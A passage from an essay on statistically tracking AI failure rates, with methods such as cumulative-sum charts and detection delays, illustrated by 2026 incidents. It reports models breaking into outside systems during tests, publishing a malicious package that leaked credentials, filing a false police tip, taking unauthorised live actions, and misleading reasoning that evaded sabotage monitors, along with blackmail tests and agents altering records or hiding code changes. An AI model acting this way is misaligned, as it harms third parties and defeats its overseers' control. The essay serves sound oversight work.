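| 15 | 14 years | 6 months | Alarm in month 5 |
| 20 | Over 40 years | 8 months | No alarm yet |

A level between 18 and 19 gives about as few false alarms as the three-sigma rule, but detects the rise in seven or eight months instead of 20. The three-sigma rule is still worth keeping for sudden jumps, which can be detected without adding up results over time.

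The tolerable rate of false alarms per chart depends on how many charts the company watches. If it tracked 100 types of failure and set an alarm level of 15 for each, it would get about seven false alarms a year. At a level of 20, it would get two or three.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If they arrive in groups of five because one faulty tool or a few users cause most of them, the standard deviation is 10 instead of 4.5 and the three-sigma limit is 50. The company should therefore measure how much past samples varied from month to month before it sets a limit.

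Hospitals have used cumulative sums for years. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to routine maternity records and found a rise in the number of babies with low Apgar scores, which are quick ratings of a newborn's condition. There were 27 such babies in a year, ten more than expected from the baseline. According to the study, investigators should check the data for errors before they look for any other cause.

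Researchers have begun testing the method on AI. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced an artificial change into the monitoring of clinical risk models in 48 trials. Doubling the alarm level cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while detections of the change fell only from 41 to 38. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a cumulative sum within single answers from a language model. When it caught the start of invented content, it took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. These results suggest that the mathematics also works for AI, but neither experiment tracked a product's failures over months of everyday use.

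A company without random samples could instead use the drug regulators' measure, which is the share of one system's reports that involve a given type of failure. That share doesn't depend on total use, but it can rise because of publicity about the failure or a monitor that looks only for that failure.

### New mechanisms and record harms

One well-documented case shows that a mechanism can cause a failure, however many other incidents there are, but it doesn't show that the danger has recently increased. With ten times as much use, somebody is more likely to run into a rare failure that was possible all along, and a better monitor is more likely to detect it. The number of new mechanisms found each year would therefore be a poor measure of risk.

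Deciding what counts as new can also be hard. When Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). The tests' designers had mistakenly left internet access open, and the models had been told they had none.

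By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Earlier models had done both in milder forms. One had rationalized its price-fixing in a simulated business, and another had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore regarded the break-ins as more severe than anything in its earlier reports on model behaviour, but not as a new kind of failure. A monitoring system that reacted only to new kinds of failure would not have flagged them.

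The severity of the worst event so far is also an unreliable sign of rising risk, because it tends to increase as events accumulate. Suppose people run an agent 1 million times in the first year, 4 million in the second and 16 million in the third, and the risk per run never changes. The third year then has a 76% chance of containing the worst event of all three years, so a new record that year is almost no evidence that the agent has become more dangerous. A record would be stronger evidence in a year that accounted for only 5% of all use.

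The record of an incident can also change later. In July, Anthropic described its most serious case as the theft of credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September summary added that the model had deleted records. A severity chart needs to allow corrections to old entries, and its editors should note when they learned the new details.

Even so, the worst harms on record are useful for planning. If an agent has deleted one company's data, other companies have good reason to check their backups, whether or not the rate of such failures is rising.

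### What stopped the failure?

Near misses become more common as use grows, so their number is a weak sign of rising risk. A better measure is the share of near misses that the company's own safeguards failed to stop. Suppose near misses rise from 100 to 1,000, and luck or outsiders stop 10 in the first year and 100 in the second. The share is 10% in both years, so the safeguards are working as well as before. If luck or outsiders had stopped 200 in the second year, the share would have risen to 20%, and the safeguards would be working less well.

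The false police tip of July 2026 was caught outside Anthropic. The company had asked its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model claimed to have seen someone matching a description but left the name and contact fields empty. Nothing at Anthropic stopped the tip, but it was marked as spam in the website's records and so never reached the police.

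In one of the break-ins, outsiders acted only after some harm had occurred. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

Luck is harder to detect, but AI developers can test for it in a way that airlines and hospitals can't. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so the stop may have been luck rather than good judgement. When a near miss ends because the model stops on its own, developers should re-run it in this way, in a sealed copy of the environment, before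 anyone credits a safeguard.

Better detection can still distort the share. A safeguard that blocks an action usually leaves a record, but a lucky escape stays unknown until someone looks for it. A company that starts searching harder will find more lucky escapes and appear to have weaker safeguards. It can avoid this by calculating the share from a random sample of logs that it reviews the same way every year.

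### How long do failures go unnoticed?

A long delay gives a failure time to spread and leaves victims unable to protect themselves. It also shows that nobody has control of the problem, which remains true however many failures are reported. The cases from 2026 differ greatly in how quickly someone noticed and who it was:

| Event | Date | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August |
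| Earliest of the three break-ins announced in July | April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, which told police on 7 October |
| Unauthorised actions in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | From 26 July | AISI itself, by 4 August at the latest |

On 27 July, Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations in the July announcement and reached two, neither of which had noticed the activity. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms the date police learned of the tip, which was 81 days after the model sent it. A tracking system that relied on victims' complaints would have missed these cases.

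In AISI's case, agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reportedly took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. Many were allegedly attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. AISI detected and contained the activity, and nobody identified any resulting harm. By contrast, OpenAI's staff didn't notice a separate case for weeks, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in the same entry.

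Anthropic's delays were shorter for later events, falling from about seven months in January to about three in April and less than three in July, mainly because the later events happened closer to the search that began in July. The decline would be encouraging if different monitors had found each event soon after it happened, but Anthropic found the April cases in a review that it began on 23 July in response to an announcement by OpenAI, and the January case while following up that review. InternetUA's *Втручання у держресурси США* (2026) also traces the October disclosures, which include the police tip, to transcript checks that began in July.

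It is just as easy to mistake better detection for worse. When a company searches its old logs for the first time, it will discover events from years ago, and the average delay for that month will rise sharply even though detection has just improved. An event from last month can't yet have a delay of a year, so the newest group of events always appears to have been detected quickly.

A fairer measure is the share of each month's known events that the company found within, say, 30 days of their happening. The company should revise the figures for past months as it discovers more events, and should separate the time taken to discover an event from the time taken to tell the victims. For the July break-ins, discovery took up to about three months and telling the victims took three days, so telling them faster would hardly have helped.

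Even this measure leaves out events that nobody ever finds. A company could test detection directly by planting known failures in its logs without telling the monitoring team. It would then record how many the team finds and how quickly. The company would know how many failures it had planted, so growth in use, publicity or real failures wouldn't change the denominator. If the share found within a day fell from 90% to 60%, the company would have clear evidence that its monitoring wasn't keeping up.

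### Many failures from one cause

Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven test runs and four models. A single outside partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left each one connected to the internet. Counting runs would give seven failures, even though they all came from one mistake that needed fixing in many places.

Failures with a shared cause may happen together. If 1,000 companies use separate tools, a flaw in one tool affects one company, but if they all use the same tool, it can affect all of them on the same day. The average failure rate beforehand can be identical in both cases, so the number of organisations that depend on one component is worth tracking before anything goes wrong.

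The size of the largest group of related failures is less reliable as a trend because it can grow simply because there are more runs. A fault that affects one run in 100,000 causes 10 failures in a million runs and 100 in 10 million. To tell whether failures are becoming more concentrated, analysts would need to compare samples with the same number of runs and investigate the causes of failure in each. They should use counts as well as percentages, since fixing every other fault would make the remaining one account for 100% of failures.

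Public registries rarely support this analysis. Kumar and colleagues record how each agent failure happened, which helps reveal common mechanisms. But they count a campaign as one record, however many attacks it contains, so their counts don't show how many failures one cause produces.

### Does the failure return after a fix?

If a problem that a company said it had fixed returns, either the fix was incomplete or something has undone it. Publicity can lead people to notice a recurrence, but it can't cause one. Recurrence is one of the most useful signs for a busy tracking team because a single confirmed case justifies reopening the investigation.

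Tracking a trend in incidents requires the date each one happened. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The next day, the OECD's incident monitor listed *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which concerned the break-ins of April to July. Counting by listing date would have made the problem appear to return within a day of the announcement. The police tip, which became public in October, also predated the fix.

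It takes many runs to show that a fix has worked. Anthropic's July review found a break-in in one of every 23,500 runs. If the risk had not changed, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no break-in in the next 23,500 comparable runs. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 70,000 clean runs, and more if failures tend to occur together, as four of the six in that review did.

Developers can get an answer sooner by recreating the conditions of an incident. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The real-world rate could differ, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

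An improvement after an alarm may also have little to do with the response, because a number that bad luck has helped to push up tends to fall afterwards whatever anyone does. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* examined English hospitals that had been warned about high death rates by a system that used cumulative sums. The relative risk of death was 38% lower a month after a warning and 52% lower after six months. But most of the fall came before the researchers expected hospitals to have received the warning letter and acted on it, and about one in five warnings could have been due to chance.

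An AI company that announces a fix after its worst month will often see a better month next. To find out whether the fix caused the improvement, the company could briefly apply it to a random half of comparable runs and compare the two halves. Withholding the fix from the other half would be irresponsible for a dangerous failure in live use, but it is reasonable for minor failures or sealed tests.

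### New models change the baseline

All these charts compare current data with a baseline, but AI companies replace their models every few months. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that prompts, users and models all change, and cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift.

Resetting the baseline for every model would be worse. Suppose each of three new models fails 25% more often than the last, and the company uses each model's average as the new baseline. The accepted number of failures in its sample would rise from 20 to 25, then 31, then 39. The failure rate would nearly double while each chart showed a stable process.

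*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes an alarm threshold for groups of AI agents that adjusts automatically to keep false alarms at a chosen rate. This could save a lot of manual work where conditions change constantly. But if the threshold keeps adjusting during a lasting rise in failures, the system may gradually treat the higher failure rate as normal.

Companies can adjust for changes in the work but not for changes in the model. Hospitals already do something similar. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* explains that fair comparisons between hospitals must account for differences in patients' risks and the number of patients treated. An AI company could likewise weight its sample so that coding, medical advice and other uses always count equally. It should compare every new model with the same fixed standard, such as 20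 failures per 10,000 conversations.

Running the old and new models side by side on the same tasks for a few weeks would show whether the model itself made the difference. The company could keep a second chart with a baseline for each model to detect changes after release. If a new model can do tasks that no earlier model could attempt, those tasks have no valid baseline, and the company should start a separate series for them.

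### Published measures invite gaming

Once customers or regulators judge a company by a number, the company has a reason to improve that number in the easiest way. It could narrow the definition of failure, move risky uses out of the sample or train its models on the situations in a published test. Even an honest company can end up with a test that is no longer very informative.

Anthropic's blackmail test may no longer reveal much about changes in risk. The company found that leading models sometimes blackmailed people in invented workplace scenarios. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. But in a follow-up to the original research, Anthropic described other failures in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The improvement on blackmail may be real, and these failures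 aren't evidence of gaming. However, a perfect score can't show further progress, or worsening behaviour that the test doesn't cover.

The best defence is to publish the definition and the results but keep the test material secret. An outside body could replace some scenarios each year and keep a few old ones so that results stay comparable. Developers should also set aside tests that nobody uses in training, as Anthropic did when it measured biased reasoning across its models.

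It also helps to publish several signs that are hard to fake all at once. A company that stops counting awkward failures will report a lower failure rate, but outsiders will then discover a larger share of the known failures. If the rate falls while that share rises, that would be a good reason for an audit.

### Better detection looks like worsening

A company that installs a better monitor will find more failures and may look worse than a competitor that hardly checks. A regulator that punished the increase would discourage the monitoring it wants.

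As with a changed reporting threshold, the remedy is to apply the new monitor to old records. Suppose reviewers found 20 failures in last year's sample and, with a better classifier, 30 in this year's. If the new classifier finds 28 in last year's sample, better detection accounts for eight of the ten additional failures, and the remaining rise from 28 to 30 could easily be chance.

This requires the company to keep some old records, which may conflict with its promises to delete users' conversations. If it can't keep them, it can run the old and new monitors together for several months and measure the difference. A company that has done neither should mark a break in the chart and start again, because no later calculation can separate the two effects.

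New monitors don't always find more incidents. Anthropic's new monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning was misleading. A fall in the count after a company introduces a new monitor therefore needs the same check as a rise.

### Can routine failures predict a catastrophe?

The hardest objection to answer is that the failures people can count may have little to do with the one they fear most. A chatbot's rate of bad medical advice could fall every month, and an agent could still cause a kind of harm no AI system had caused before. No statistical method can calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from failures with different causes.

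The events of 2026 support this objection. According to the notes on Mythos Preview's system card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. Extending that trend would not have predicted the behaviour of the later Mythos 5, which was the most willing of the models Anthropic tested to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

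The earlier price-fixing and credential searches had given some warning, however, by revealing the same biased reasoning and recklessness on a smaller scale. They suggested what kind of failure to look for, though not how severe it could become. As with minor accidents in mines, a routine failure is most useful as a warning when it shares a cause with the serious one. A developer could respond by asking what would have happened if the model had been more capable, had wider access or had met fewer safeguards, and then testing that situation in a sealed environment.

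For dangers that have no milder form, a company needs other evidence. It can test whether a model can carry out a catastrophic act and whether the model's safeguards hold under deliberate attack. Poor results should be enough to delay a release, even if every measure of everyday failures is improving.

If a model hid its failures, every rate based on its own logs would be too low. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the four break-ins. A company could look for such attempts elsewhere by comparing what an agent reports with network and server records that the agent can't change. It could treat any unexplained mismatch as a serious event, even if nobody was harmed.
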